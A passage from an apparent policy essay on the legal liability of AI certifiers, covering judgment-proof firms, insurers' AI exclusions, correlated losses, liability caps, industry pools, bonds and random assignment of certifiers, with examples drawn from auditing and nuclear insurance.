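Suppose a $1 million test lowers the chance of a $10 billion disaster by 0.001. The test saves society 0.001 × $10 billion, or $10 million on average. The certifier could lose only $20 million in a disaster, so the test saves it 0.001 × $20 million, or $20,000 on average. Even if a court were certain to hold the certifier liable after a disaster, running the test would leave it $980,000 worse off on average.

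The harm is 500 times what the certifier can pay, so a test that makes disaster less likely is worth only 1/500 as much to the certifier as to society. Society should want a $1 million test that reduces the chance of disaster by just 0.01 percentage points. For the certifier to want the same test, it would have to reduce the chance by five percentage points. That is possible only if the model has at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and few models that anyone would consider releasing can be that dangerous.

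The certifier could ask the developer to pay for the test. A developer that could afford $10 billion in damages, and expected to owe them, would value the test at up to $10 million and should agree. Some developers are that rich. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's money on hand at about $131 billion. But then the developer would be paying for the test because of its own liability, and the certifier's liability would add almost nothing.

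Shavell also found that people with limited assets take on too much risky work. He imagined an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. Strict liability could have a similar effect on certification. If the chance of disaster were 0.1%, a firm with $10 billion to lose would face an expected cost of $10 million and turn down a $1 million fee. The firm with $20 million would face an expected cost of $20,000 and take the job. Heavy liability could therefore send the most dangerous models to the certifiers with the least to lose, including thinly funded subsidiaries of large firms.

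### Lying is easier to deter

Now suppose the same certifier has found a serious flaw and stands to gain $2 million by passing the model anyway. Leaving reputation aside, it would break even if the lie carried a 10% chance of losing everything. At 20%, the expected cost is $4 million, so it should refuse. At 1%, the expected cost is only $200,000, so it profits from the lie unless it also expects to lose enough in reputation.

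The $10 billion does not appear in this calculation. The threat of a lawsuit prevents a lie if the certifier has enough to lose compared with the $2 million, however much harm the model could do. But the threatened loss must be much closer to the size of the harm to make the certifier pay for an expensive test that reduces a small risk.

Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, separate two problems that earlier writers had treated as one. A wrongdoer may be unable to pay, or may never be made to pay. The usual answer to the second problem is a larger penalty. If only one lying certifier in 100 has to pay, the penalty must exceed $200 million to deter a $2 million gain. A certifier with $20 million cannot pay that much, so raising the penalty cannot make up for the low chance that it gets caught.

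The example also overstates how much the threat of a lawsuit deters lying, because it counts the insurer's money as something the certifier could lose. If the certifier has $5 million of its own and $15 million of insurance, it can lose only the $5 million. A 20% chance of losing that is an expected loss of $1 million, which is less than it gains by lying. Insurers usually refuse to pay for proven fraud, but this would mostly hurt the victims, since the certifier would still lose no more than $5 million.

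### What certifiers have and what disasters cost

Many AI evaluators are closer in size to the imaginary certifier than to the developers they examine. METR, which tests frontier models but does not certify them, received $17 million in 2024 through the Audacious Project, which gathers money from large donors. It has struggled to hire enough researchers despite its funding, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. Irregular, the firm behind the hacking tests that went wrong, announced in 2025 that it had raised $80 million from investors. Both need this money for staff and computing, so little would be left to pay victims.

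The large accounting firms look far richer. In the 2025 financial year, the four largest reported worldwide revenue of from about $40 billion (KPMG) to about $70 billion (Deloitte). But most of that money goes to staff and partners each year, and the firms in each country are separate legal entities. The same was true of Andersen, which paid Enron's investors only about $100 million.

Even solvent accounting firms have rarely paid more than a few hundred million dollars over their audits. In one of the largest known settlements, Ernst & Young agreed in 1992 to pay the US government $400 million over its audits of failed savings banks. PwC's $335 million settlement over its audits of Colonial Bank is also among the largest.

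Disasters can cost far more. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers, and the insurance firm Parametrix estimated that it cost the largest American companies $5.4 billion. The White House put the damage from NotPetya, a 2017 cyberattack that spread from Ukraine, at $10 billion. BP has said the Deepwater Horizon oil spill cost it about $65 billion. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that Covid-19 would cost the United States $16 trillion.

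| Event | Cost | Share that $400 million would cover |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest property loss that counts as catastrophic in the FRONTIER Act | Just over $1 billion | About 40% |
| CrowdStrike outage | $5.4 billion | 7% |
| NotPetya | $10 billion | 4% |
| Deepwater Horizon | $65 billion | 0.6% |
| Covid-19 in the United States | $16 trillion | 0.0025% |

A very large accounting firm might therefore survive if a court made it pay part of the loss from a disaster that only just counted as a catastrophe. No accounting firm or AI developer could pay for a pandemic.

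A company can be liable without limit and still lack the money to pay. Japanese law made the power company TEPCO liable without limit for nuclear accidents when its Fukushima plant melted down in 2011. TEPCO had only ¥120 billion of cover, and the government had to provide trillions of yen so that victims could get compensation.

A certifier's limited funds may also affect whether anyone sues it. An injured patient's lawyer may see little reason to sue a certifier that has $20 million if the developer has $131 billion. A business customer may have more reason to, because its contract with the developer can limit the developer's liability. OpenAI's standard terms, for example, limit it to what the customer paid over the previous 12 months.

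### What insurance a certifier could buy

A certifier would normally buy professional liability insurance, which pays when someone sues over careless work. Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026) explains that such policies generally require a wrongful act by the policyholder. That could be a problem for a company whose AI agent went wrong by itself, but less so for a certifier, since a claimant would accuse it of carelessly approving the system.

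Many existing insurance policies cover AI only because their wording doesn't exclude it. Insurers call this *silent* cover. The insurance broker Aon says more than 90% of insured AI risks are covered this way, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*.

Insurers have begun to remove AI risks from liability cover. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* describes one form that excludes injuries and property damage arising from generative AI. Rosanes, in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reports that an insurance marketplace found 4,078 records of such exclusions in state filings up to 31 July, of which 2,369 were in force.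 The count is by state, so one insurer's exclusion may appear in it many times.

General liability policies usually exclude professional services, so the exclusions in a certifier's professional liability policy matter more. The insurer Hamilton Select has an exclusion for claims involving the policyholder's own use of generative AI. A certifier has to run a model to test it, and an insurer might argue that this counts as use.

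W.R. Berkley's exclusion is broader. It applies to claims arising from the actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI "by any person or entity". That would exclude almost every claim over a wrongly approved AI system, even if the certifier's staff had not used AI themselves. An AI certifier with this clause in its policy would therefore have almost no cover for its main business.

It is unclear how often insurers will use these exclusions. State regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI by April 2026, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. But AIG, which has permission, says it has no current plans to use it. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has warned insurers that if they impose AI exclusions, it will tell clients to look elsewhere.

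A few insurers sell AI policies, mostly to companies that build or use AI. Armilla offers up to $25 million per customer. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) and Munich Re offer up to $50 million. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* warns that some AI policies cover only a listed model used for its declared purpose, and others exclude systems whose workings the policyholder cannot explain. The second exclusion could rule out most frontier models.

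The leading developers cannot buy much more insurance. CSIS says OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though another person familiar with the policy put the amount much lower, according to *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, said that billions of dollars of such cover "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". When Anthropic filed to go public, it warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, as National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* reports.

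A certifier might not want such a policy even if it could find one. In Shavell's example, a person with $30,000 would spend 70% of the premium for full cover on losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. For the certifier with $20 million, that share would be 99.8%. If a disaster had a 0.1% chance, a fair premium for $10 billion of cover would be $10 million, ten times the certifier's fee, while its expected loss without insurance would be only $20,000.

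### Can the insurer see how careful the certifier is?

Insurance can make a certifier more or less careful, depending on what the insurer can observe. A policy that covers the full $10 billion illustrates Shavell's argument. If the insurer can see whether the certifier runs the $1 million test, it can lower the premium by the $10 million that the test saves on average. Because the certifier has to pay the premium now, it comes out $9 million ahead by running the test, even though it could never pay for the disaster itself.

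If the insurer cannot see whether the certifier ran the test, the premium is the same either way, and the certifier gains nothing by running it. It would then have less reason to be careful than it had without insurance, when its own $20 million was at stake. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, reached the same conclusion about laws that require people to buy liability insurance.

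Real policies are much smaller. An insurer that owes at most $50 million would save 0.001 × $50 million, or $50,000, if the certifier ran the test, so it would not offer a $1 million discount. A policy of this size can encourage care against ordinary accidents, but the insurer has as little reason as the certifier to care about losses above the limit.

Trout, Dattani and Kvist are more hopeful in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*. They argue that insurers profit from measuring risk accurately and will therefore write standards, pay for safety research and audit their customers. Their best precedent is Underwriters' Laboratories, which insurers funded to study the fire risks of electricity and which later approved the extinguisher that injured Hempstead. All three authors work for or advise AIUC, so they have a commercial interest in the argument. But some AI insurers do test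 the systems they cover. Munich Re, for example, evaluated an AI mortgage-screening tool before insuring its performance, so it stood to lose money if its evaluation was wrong.

Cyber insurance has a less encouraging history. A 2025 study by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, as summarised by CSIS, found that insurers competed on price and coverage instead of making customers improve their security. Their checks were shallow and they enforced them inconsistently. An insurer that demands expensive precautions can lose customers to one that asks only for a completed form, just as a strict certifier can lose clients to a lenient one.

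An insurer could probably check some of a certifier's work by requiring good records and repeating a sample of tests, as the engineers in Gujarat repeated the auditors' pollution readings. The insurer would find it much harder to judge whether the tests could find a danger that nobody has seen yet. Insurers may also lack access to the models. CSIS cites a June 2026 analysis by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which found that restricted releases and outdated public tests left insurers unable to evaluate frontier models.

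### One mistake, a thousand claims

Insurers can cover house fires because few houses burn down in the same year. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each buy $10 million of cover and each has a 1% chance of a claim in any year. If the accidents are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year, totaling $100 million. The chance of more than 20 claims is below 0.2%, so an insurer with $200 million could pay every claim in almost any year.

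Now suppose all 1,000 hospitals use the same AI model, and there is a 1% chance each year that a flaw disables all their networks at once. The average cost is still $100 million a year, but the insurer owes nothing in most years and $10 billion in a year when the flaw strikes. If it has only $200 million, it is judgment-proof too, and the hospitals will get 2% of what it promised them.

Insurers have this problem with AI because thousands of companies rely on a few models. Aon's Kevin Kalinich told the Financial Times that insurers could not afford one AI provider's mistake turning into 1,000 or 10,000 losses. For much the same reason, private insurers have avoided very large nuclear and terrorism risks unless governments shared the cost.

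Insuring certifiers adds another source of correlated losses. A certifier that gives forty clients the same test may approve forty unsafe systems if the test misses a flaw they share. Covering ten certifiers would not spread an insurer's risk much if they all used the same public tests. Common standards help courts decide whether a certifier was careful, but they also make it more likely that every certifier will overlook the same danger.

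### Does liability have to match the harm?

Supporters of liability can reply that damages only need to be enough to outweigh what a certifier gains by cutting corners, even if they are less than the harm. This is a good answer for deliberate lies. In the example, $20 million was enough to deter a $2 million gain if the chance of liability was above 10%.

The threat of liability works less well if the client can offer the certifier more than it has to lose. Investors expected Anthropic to be worth over $1 trillion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. A developer worth $1 trillion would lose $1 billion if a delayed release reduced its value by 0.1%. To avoid that loss, it could promise a small certifier $30 million of future work. That is more than the certifier's entire $20 million, so even certain liability would not deter the certifier unless its staff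 also feared prison or the loss of their careers.

Shavell's model also partly supports the reply when the concern is carelessness. Under strict liability, a test saves the certifier money only by making a disaster less likely, but under negligence, a certifier that meets the standard of care isn't liable. Suppose a model has a 6% chance of causing a catastrophe, a $1 million test would reduce it to 5.9%, and the standard of care requires the test. Under strict liability, the test saves the certifier 0.1% of $20 million, or $20,000. Under negligence, it removes a 6% chance of losing $20 million, which is worth $1.2 million. The certifier would therefore run the test under negligence, even though it could pay only a five-hundredth of the harm.

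But this AI model is unusually dangerous. If the chance of catastrophe were 0.3%, meeting the standard would save the certifier only $60,000, far less than the test costs. The calculation also assumes that a careless certifier pays for any disaster that follows. In a real court, the victims would probably lose on causation, because a test that reduces the risk from 6% to 5.9% would prevent only one disaster in 60.

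MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, adds that strict liability can produce more care than negligence if care costs money. Shavell had treated care as effort that did not reduce a person's assets. A certifier that spends $1 million on a test has $1 million less for victims to take later, so if a disaster bankrupts it anyway, its owners would have lost that money even without the test. This makes little difference when disasters are very rare, since a 0.2% chance of bankruptcy reduces the expected cost of the $1 million test by only $2,000.

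A certifier may also prevent some catastrophes while trying to avoid smaller claims. The hospital accident caused $30 million of direct losses to patients and the hospital, and most failures of AI systems will cost less than that. If a certifier tests agents against hidden instructions because it fears ordinary lawsuits, the same tests might stop a much larger attack. But they would do little to show whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and that danger may never cause a small accident that prompts a certifier to look for it.

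### When nobody is left to sue

These calculations all assume that victims can go to court after the disaster. A catastrophe that killed most people or brought down governments would leave few claimants, and perhaps no judges to order payment or banks to process it. Even a certifier with unlimited money would then have almost no chance of being held liable. Bloomberg Law also says that insurance may become largely irrelevant if AI causes harm on a civilisational scale.

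The certifier's staff would suffer in such a disaster too, so they have a strong personal reason to prevent it, with or without liability rules. The threat of being sued could still affect how they test for smaller dangers, as long as courts would still be operating afterward.

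## What rules would make certifiers' liability effective?

A certifier that hides a flaw needs a different deterrent from one that never looked for it. To stop certifiers from hiding flaws, the law has to make the expected punishment larger than what a client can offer them to stay quiet. To get them to look for flaws, it has to make skipping a test cost them more than running it. Most proposals work better against one of these failures than the other.

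### A percentage of the damages or a multiple of the fee

In 2001 Partnoy proposed making auditors and other gatekeepers strictly liable when a client had to pay damages for securities fraud. An auditor would be liable even if it proved that it had investigated carefully. But it could limit its liability to a percentage of the client's, as long as it published the percentage and did not go below a legal minimum. Investors could see, for example, that one auditor had accepted 20% of its client's liability and another only 5%.

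Coffee also came to favour strict liability for auditors, but with a different limit. *Strict Liability for Gatekeepers* (Partnoy, 2004) describes his cap as a multiple, for example ten, of the highest annual revenue the auditor had recently received from the client. Ten times Andersen's fees from Enron in 2000 would have been $520 million, or $250 million if only the audit fee counted. Five percent of the $7.2 billion that Enron's investors recovered would have been $360 million. Andersen's firms actually paid about $100 million.

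Partnoy thought the two formulas would cost auditors similar amounts on average. A study of 1,240 American companies found an average audit fee of $1.3 million a year, so ten times the fee would be $13 million. Settlements of securities class actions averaged between about $15 million and $24 million from 2000 to 2002. But the amounts owed under the two formulas would differ greatly in individual cases. Once losses exceed a cap based on fees, an auditor owes the same for a huge fraud as for a moderate one. Such a cap also discourages an auditor from charging more to audit a suspicious client, because every extra $1 million in fees adds $10 million to its possible liability.

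Coffee objected that the four large audit firms would probably all offer the minimum percentage, and that managers who wanted a lenient auditor would prefer a low percentage. Partnoy conceded that managers might do this, which is why he wanted a legal minimum. Coffee also feared that a percentage of a huge loss could bankrupt an auditor. Partnoy replied that settlements above several hundred million dollars were rare. That is a fair answer for securities fraud but not for an AI catastrophe. Five percent of a $10 billion loss is $500 million, which is 25 times what a certifier with $20 million could pay.

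Coffee's cap deters lies better, because the possible damages grow with the fees that tempt the certifier. If a false certificate would secure three more years of fees and the certifier could owe ten years' worth, lying breaks even at a 30% chance of liability, whatever the size of the client. Partnoy's percentage encourages testing more, because the certifier pays more when the harm is greater, until it runs out of money.

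### When honest clients leave first

In *Gatekeeper Liability*, Hamdani (2003) warned that wider liability might drive away only law-abiding clients. Suppose a certifier charges each of 100 developers $1 million, and ten of them are hiding serious flaws. Under a new strict liability rule, the certifier expects to pay $20 million in damages for each of those ten. It cannot tell which they are, so it spreads the $200 million over all 100 and raises its fee to $3 million.

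If a certificate is worth $5 million to each of the 90 honest developers, nobody leaves and only the fee changes. If it is worth only $2.5 million to them, they stop buying, and the certifier has to charge the other ten developers $21 million each. If a certificate is worth $30 million to each of those ten, they pay, and the new rule has driven out only honest developers. If it is worth $10 million to them, they leave too and the market closes. Langenbucher cites the same three possible outcomes from Hamdani's analysis.

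Hamdani also recognised that liability gives gatekeepers a reason to check their clients more carefully. If the certifier could expose nine of the ten bad developers by spending another $500,000 on each applicant, it would spend $50 million to avoid $180 million in damages. It could then charge about $1.8 million, so the honest developers would stay. His warning therefore matters most for dangers that no affordable test can reveal. It also matters more for small developers than for the leading ones, because the leading ones could lose far more from a delayed release than from a higher fee.

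### Strict liability without settled standards

Langenbucher argues that strict liability would suit AI certifiers even less than it would suit financial auditors. Accountants broadly agree on what makes an error "material", but researchers and lawyers still dispute what "fairness" and "explainability" mean. The bias audits that New York City requires for some hiring software use a measure that catches some kinds of discrimination and misses others. Under strict liability, an auditor that calculated this measure correctly might still have to pay for discrimination that nobody had asked it to look for.

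She expects the uncertainty to make lawsuits and insurance expensive and to lead nervous certifiers to recommend unnecessary precautions. A certifier also usually sees only part of the system, so the developer can often prevent the harm more cheaply.

Unsettled standards also complicate negligence claims, because the claimant has to show what a careful certifier would have done. Partnoy favours strict liability partly because it spares courts that decision. Even then, a court has to decide whether the system caused a harm that the law recognises. That is difficult if the complaint is that a hiring tool was unfair, and much easier if a model helped someone kill 60 people. Langenbucher's objection is therefore weaker for the most dangerous systems, although her point that the developer can prevent harm more cheaply still applies. Lawmakers could respond by making developers strictly liable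 and certifiers liable only for negligence.

### Laventhol & Horwath and the fear of ruin

Defenders of liability caps often point to Laventhol & Horwath, the seventh-largest accounting firm in the United States, which filed for bankruptcy in November 1990 while facing more than 100 lawsuits. It was a partnership without limited liability, and hundreds of current and former partners, including many who had never worked on the disputed audits, eventually agreed to pay a total of nearly $50 million.

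The bankruptcy shows that lawsuits can threaten a large audit firm, but nobody can say whether they alone would have closed this one, which also had heavy debts and had expanded quickly before the economy slowed. American states soon began to allow limited liability partnerships like Andersen's, which protect innocent partners from personal ruin. Lawmakers therefore do not need to cap a certifier's liability just to give its staff that protection.

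Lawsuits may be expensive even for an auditor that wins in court. *Why Do Auditors Fail?* (Coffee 2019) recounts that PwC paid $50 million towards a settlement over the Brazilian oil company Petrobras to avoid an appeal, after a judge had dismissed the claims against PwC. If careful firms often have to pay like this, liability gives them less reason to be careful and more reason to avoid risky clients. A cap on liability limits this problem, but it also limits what firms pay when they are at fault.

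Germany now limits auditors' liability more strictly for ordinary negligence than for gross negligence. Before the Wirecard scandal, an auditor of a listed company owed its client at most €4 million for a negligent audit, even a grossly negligent one. That is less than 0.3% of the €1.5 billion that Wirecard's administrator is claiming from EY. Since July 2021, the cap for these audits has been €16 million for ordinary negligence, and there has been no cap for gross negligence. The reform did not give investors a new right to sue.

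Auditors' liability for an honest mistake is now capped at a level they can survive, but they may have to pay the whole loss after a terrible audit. The same approach could work for AI certifiers if judges could tell honest mistakes from terrible work. But the low cap would still give certifiers little reason to make an ordinary test programme excellent. The higher liability would also do little to deter a firm that had only €20 million.

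### Would anyone certify AI without protection?

Some supporters of immunity argue that no sensible firm would accept a $1 million fee if one mistake could cost billions. The argument has precedents. Rating agencies withheld their consent when Dodd-Frank exposed them to more liability. In 1976, insurers refused to cover American manufacturers of a swine flu vaccine, and the manufacturers would not supply it until Congress made the federal government the defendant in any lawsuits. Large firms have the most to lose, so unlimited liability could keep out the certifiers most able to pay damages.

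AI evaluators already work without statutory immunity, so lawmakers need not assume that every firm would refuse to certify without it. But few evaluators have given a formal approval that might make them liable for a catastrophe, so their willingness to work today is weak evidence that they would accept that risk. Lawmakers could start with a cap on liability and lower it if too few firms applied. Full immunity would remove the deterrent before anyone knows how much protection certifiers need.

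### When nobody has to pay

If a certificate protects its holder from all damages, the developer of a more dangerous model can offer a lenient certifier far more money. If a model has a 0.3% chance of causing $10 billion of harm, this protection is worth $30 million to its developer. If the chance is 0.001%, it is worth only $100,000. If the law also makes the certifier immune, neither the developer nor the certifier has to fear damages.

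If lawmakers want to protect either the developer or the certifier from lawsuits, the certifier is the better choice, because the developer controls the model and usually has much more money. A developer that remains liable also has a reason to want its model tested properly, though it may not want anyone else to see the results. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would follow this approach, but it would leave certifiers with little to fear from lawsuits after a catastrophe.

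A partial shield from liability could encourage developers to seek certification. One version is a *rebuttable presumption*, under which the court assumes that a certified developer was careful unless the victim proves otherwise. Connecticut's pilot programme is broadly similar. According to AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, certification there would help companies in court without shielding them completely.

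The value of a presumption depends on what can defeat it. Under the US SAFETY Act of 2002, sellers of government-certified anti-terrorism products get a presumption in their favour if someone sues them after an attack. Claimants can overcome it only by proving that the seller committed fraud or wilful misconduct when it gave information to the government, so a seller that honestly submits careless tests keeps the presumption. An AI law could instead let victims defeat the presumption with evidence of carelessness, such as records showing that the developer ignored test results.

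Lawmakers could also end a developer's liability shield when officials revoke its certificate. Officials may not discover a bad approval until after a disaster, so a revocation that affected only later accidents would leave the developer protected from the claims that mattered most. Cancelling the shield from the beginning would give developers a strong reason to avoid careless certifiers. But cancelling forty developers' shields because of one certifier's misconduct would punish honest developers too, and officials might hesitate to do it. They would find it easier to cancel the shield of a developer that had misled its certifier or changed the model without telling the certifier.

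### Letting the insurer choose the tester

An AI Frontiers essay criticises the US plans for independent verification organisations because developers would usually choose and pay them. It proposes compulsory liability insurance instead, so that the insurer judging a model's risk would have its own money at stake.

For this to work against catastrophes, the policies would have to be very large. In the earlier example, an insurer would break even on the $1 million test only if it stood to owe at least $1 billion in a catastrophe. That is more than three times the $300 million of cover that OpenAI reportedly has.

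If a law required $1 billion of cover today, developers might be unable to buy it and so unable to release frontier models. People who fear these models might welcome this, since the public would otherwise bear a risk that no insurer would accept. But insurers may also refuse because they lack data or access, which would hold back safe models too. A law could start by requiring only as much cover as insurers already sell, then raise the amount each year. Regulators would also have to check the insurers' tests, given the record of cyber insurers.

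Compulsory insurance mainly addresses insufficient testing. It also reduces testers' temptation to lie, because a tester working for the insurer doesn't depend on the developer for its next contract. The insurer could still prefer lenient tests if it earned more from selling policies than it expected to pay in claims.

### An industry pool

Making companies in an industry share the cost of an accident can raise more money than any single insurer would provide. Under the US Price-Anderson Act of 1957, for example, the operator of a large nuclear reactor must buy about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator must contribute up to about $166 million for each of its reactors, in annual instalments, no matter whose reactor failed. The insurance and the pool together provide about $16 billion. The operators owe nothing above that, and Congress would have to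 decide how to help the remaining victims.

The five largest AI developers could likewise each promise to pay up to $10 billion after a catastrophe. This would create a fund of up to $50 billion without anyone setting money aside now. Each developer would also have up to $10 billion at stake in its rivals' safety, so it would have reason to object if one of them hired a careless certifier. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear operators set up an institute that inspects their plants and compares their performance. Their shared liability may have encouraged this, although they also feared regulators and the public.

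Critics see the limit on nuclear liability as a subsidy, because operators don't have to insure against the worst accidents. Compensation for the Fukushima disaster has already cost several times $16 billion. Operators also contribute the same amount to the shared pool for a safe reactor as for a dangerous one, so the contribution gives them little reason to improve safety. An AI pool could charge more to developers whose models failed independent tests. If every developer paid the same, a careless one would pass much of its risk on to its competitors.

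A pool of five AI developers would also be far less diverse than one covering more than 90 nuclear reactors. One AI catastrophe might ruin several of the companies that had promised to pay. A government could cover losses above the pool's limit, but free public cover would make it cheaper to release a dangerous model. The government could instead charge each developer a fee based on its model's risk, but it would then need its own good tests of that risk.

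Price-Anderson also covers suppliers and contractors that share the blame for an accident. An AI version that covered certifiers would help victims get paid and might persuade more firms to become certifiers. But a careless certifier would then pay little itself, so the law would need another way to punish it.

### A small accident that might have been a disaster

In a 2024 paper, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed another way to make developers pay for risking disasters that would bankrupt them. When a smaller accident showed that a developer had risked a much larger one, the developer would owe *punitive damages*, which go beyond the victim's actual loss. It would pay while it still had the money, even if the larger disaster never happened.

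Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing a $10 million accident and a 0.01% chance of causing a $100 billion catastrophe. The catastrophe's expected cost is 0.0001 × $100 billion, or $10 million. If the developer could never pay for the catastrophe itself, a court could collect this expected cost by adding punitive damages when the smaller accident happens. Only one such model in 100 causes that accident, so the punitive damages would have to be $10 million ÷ 0.01, or $1 billion.

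A court would find it very hard to calculate that figure. If the true chance of catastrophe were 0.001%, the damages should be $100 million, and no expert could reliably tell the two chances apart. The US Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages will seldom be constitutional if they are ten or more times the victim's loss, and here they would be 100 times. The Court has sometimes considered the harm a defendant's conduct could have caused, so a developer would not be certain to win. A statute authorising these damages might improve the claimant's chances.

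Developers would have a reason to hide small accidents if the penalties for them were large. A law could reduce the damages for a developer that reported an accident promptly. Punitive damages would still not cover dangers that never cause a smaller accident, such as an AI system helping someone make biological weapons.

The proposal works much better against rich developers than against certifiers, which could not pay such awards. Still, a developer that might have to pay $1 billion would want tests that could reveal the underlying danger. The proposal would help mainly with insufficient testing, and only if the developer did not just pay the certifier to conceal the results.

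### Punishing the missing test

Lawmakers do not have to wait for an accident to punish a certifier. They could require it to deposit a bond, which it would lose if inspectors found that it had faked a result or skipped a required test. If the bond were $10 million and inspectors thoroughly checked one approval in four, cheating would cost the certifier $2.5 million on average, more than the $2 million it might gain by lying or the $1 million it might save by skipping the test. The calculation would be the same whether the model could cause $10 million of harm or $10 billion.

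This would penalise both failures only if inspectors could recognise them. Inspectors can repeat a standard test or see from the records that nobody ran it, but they cannot easily punish a certifier for failing to invent a better one. A $10 million bond could also keep small specialists out of the market, although a bank could guarantee it for a fee. Regulators could instead hold back part of each certification fee for several years and pay it only if the certifier's work passed later inspections. New firms could afford this more easily, but the amount withheld may be too small to deter lying.

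Licence loss also does not depend on how much money the certifier has. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports the FRONTIER Act partly because of the threat of licence loss. He adds that certifiers would compete on reputation, since no developer would want a slow or incompetent one.

But a developer may value speed and a low price more than a demanding examination. Coffee makes this argument about auditors, whose clients may want a deferential, cursory audit. If so, auditors will compete by cutting costs rather than by finding more problems. He reports that audit regulators around the world found deficiencies in 40% of the audits they inspected in 2017, and suggests that a similar error rate would be unacceptable in surgery.

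Coffee proposes that regulators publish comparable grades for auditors, on a curve so that not everyone could get a high mark. Shareholders with perhaps 10% of a company could then propose a new auditor for a vote. An AI regulator could grade certifiers the same way, and large customers or insurers could refuse certificates from the worst ones. Regulators could use public grades to punish mediocre testing without closing a firm, which helps if there are too few certifiers to lose one. The regulator would still need staff who understood the tests well enough to grade them.

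### Making it personal

A certifier's staff may not care enough about a penalty that falls only on the firm. Since 2008, British law has required the partner in charge of an audit to sign the report in their own name. The accounting researchers Joseph Carcello and Chan Li found in 2013 that audits improved and fees rose after this change. The United States began requiring firms to name the partner in a separate public form in 2017, but later research found no clear improvement in audits. Signing an opinion personally may have more effect than being named in a database, but the two countries also differ in many other ways.

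A signature makes it harder for the signer to blame someone else, so it can discourage both lies and careless work. It has little effect if the signer couldn't order more tests or refuse the client. A law could require that signers have both powers.

Criminal penalties are more useful against lies, because a client may be able to offer a certifier more money than the certifier could ever lose in court, but it cannot serve an employee's prison sentence. However, a law that punishes only knowing falsehoods gives staff a reason to test less. Extending prison sentences to ordinary mistakes would be a poor solution, because experts might refuse to certify any new kind of model. A fixed minimum set of tests would do more to stop certifiers from skipping tests that might reveal problems.

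### Taking the choice away from the client

All these penalties are meant to outweigh the client's money. A regulator could also reduce what the certifier gains from lying by assigning certifiers at random and paying them from a common fund, as the researchers in Gujarat did with pollution auditors. A lenient certifier could then no longer expect the same developer to hire it again. If the possible gain fell from $2 million to $100,000, a penalty of $1 million would deter a lie whenever the chance of punishment exceeded 10%.

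Developers could reasonably object to giving their secrets to a firm they had not chosen, especially one that worked closely with a rival. The regulator could let them reject a certifier for a conflict of interest or poor security, but not for being strict. Random assignment would also achieve little if only two firms could examine a frontier model, since each would expect to be assigned the same developers again.

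Even when certifiers are assigned to clients, a firm that gets the same fee and the same number of clients whatever it does may test as little as possible. An AI regulator would therefore also have to reward accuracy, as the Gujarat programme did. It could plant known flaws in test versions of a model and pay certifiers for each one they found. This would reward better searching, but only for the kinds of flaw that the regulator knew how to plant.
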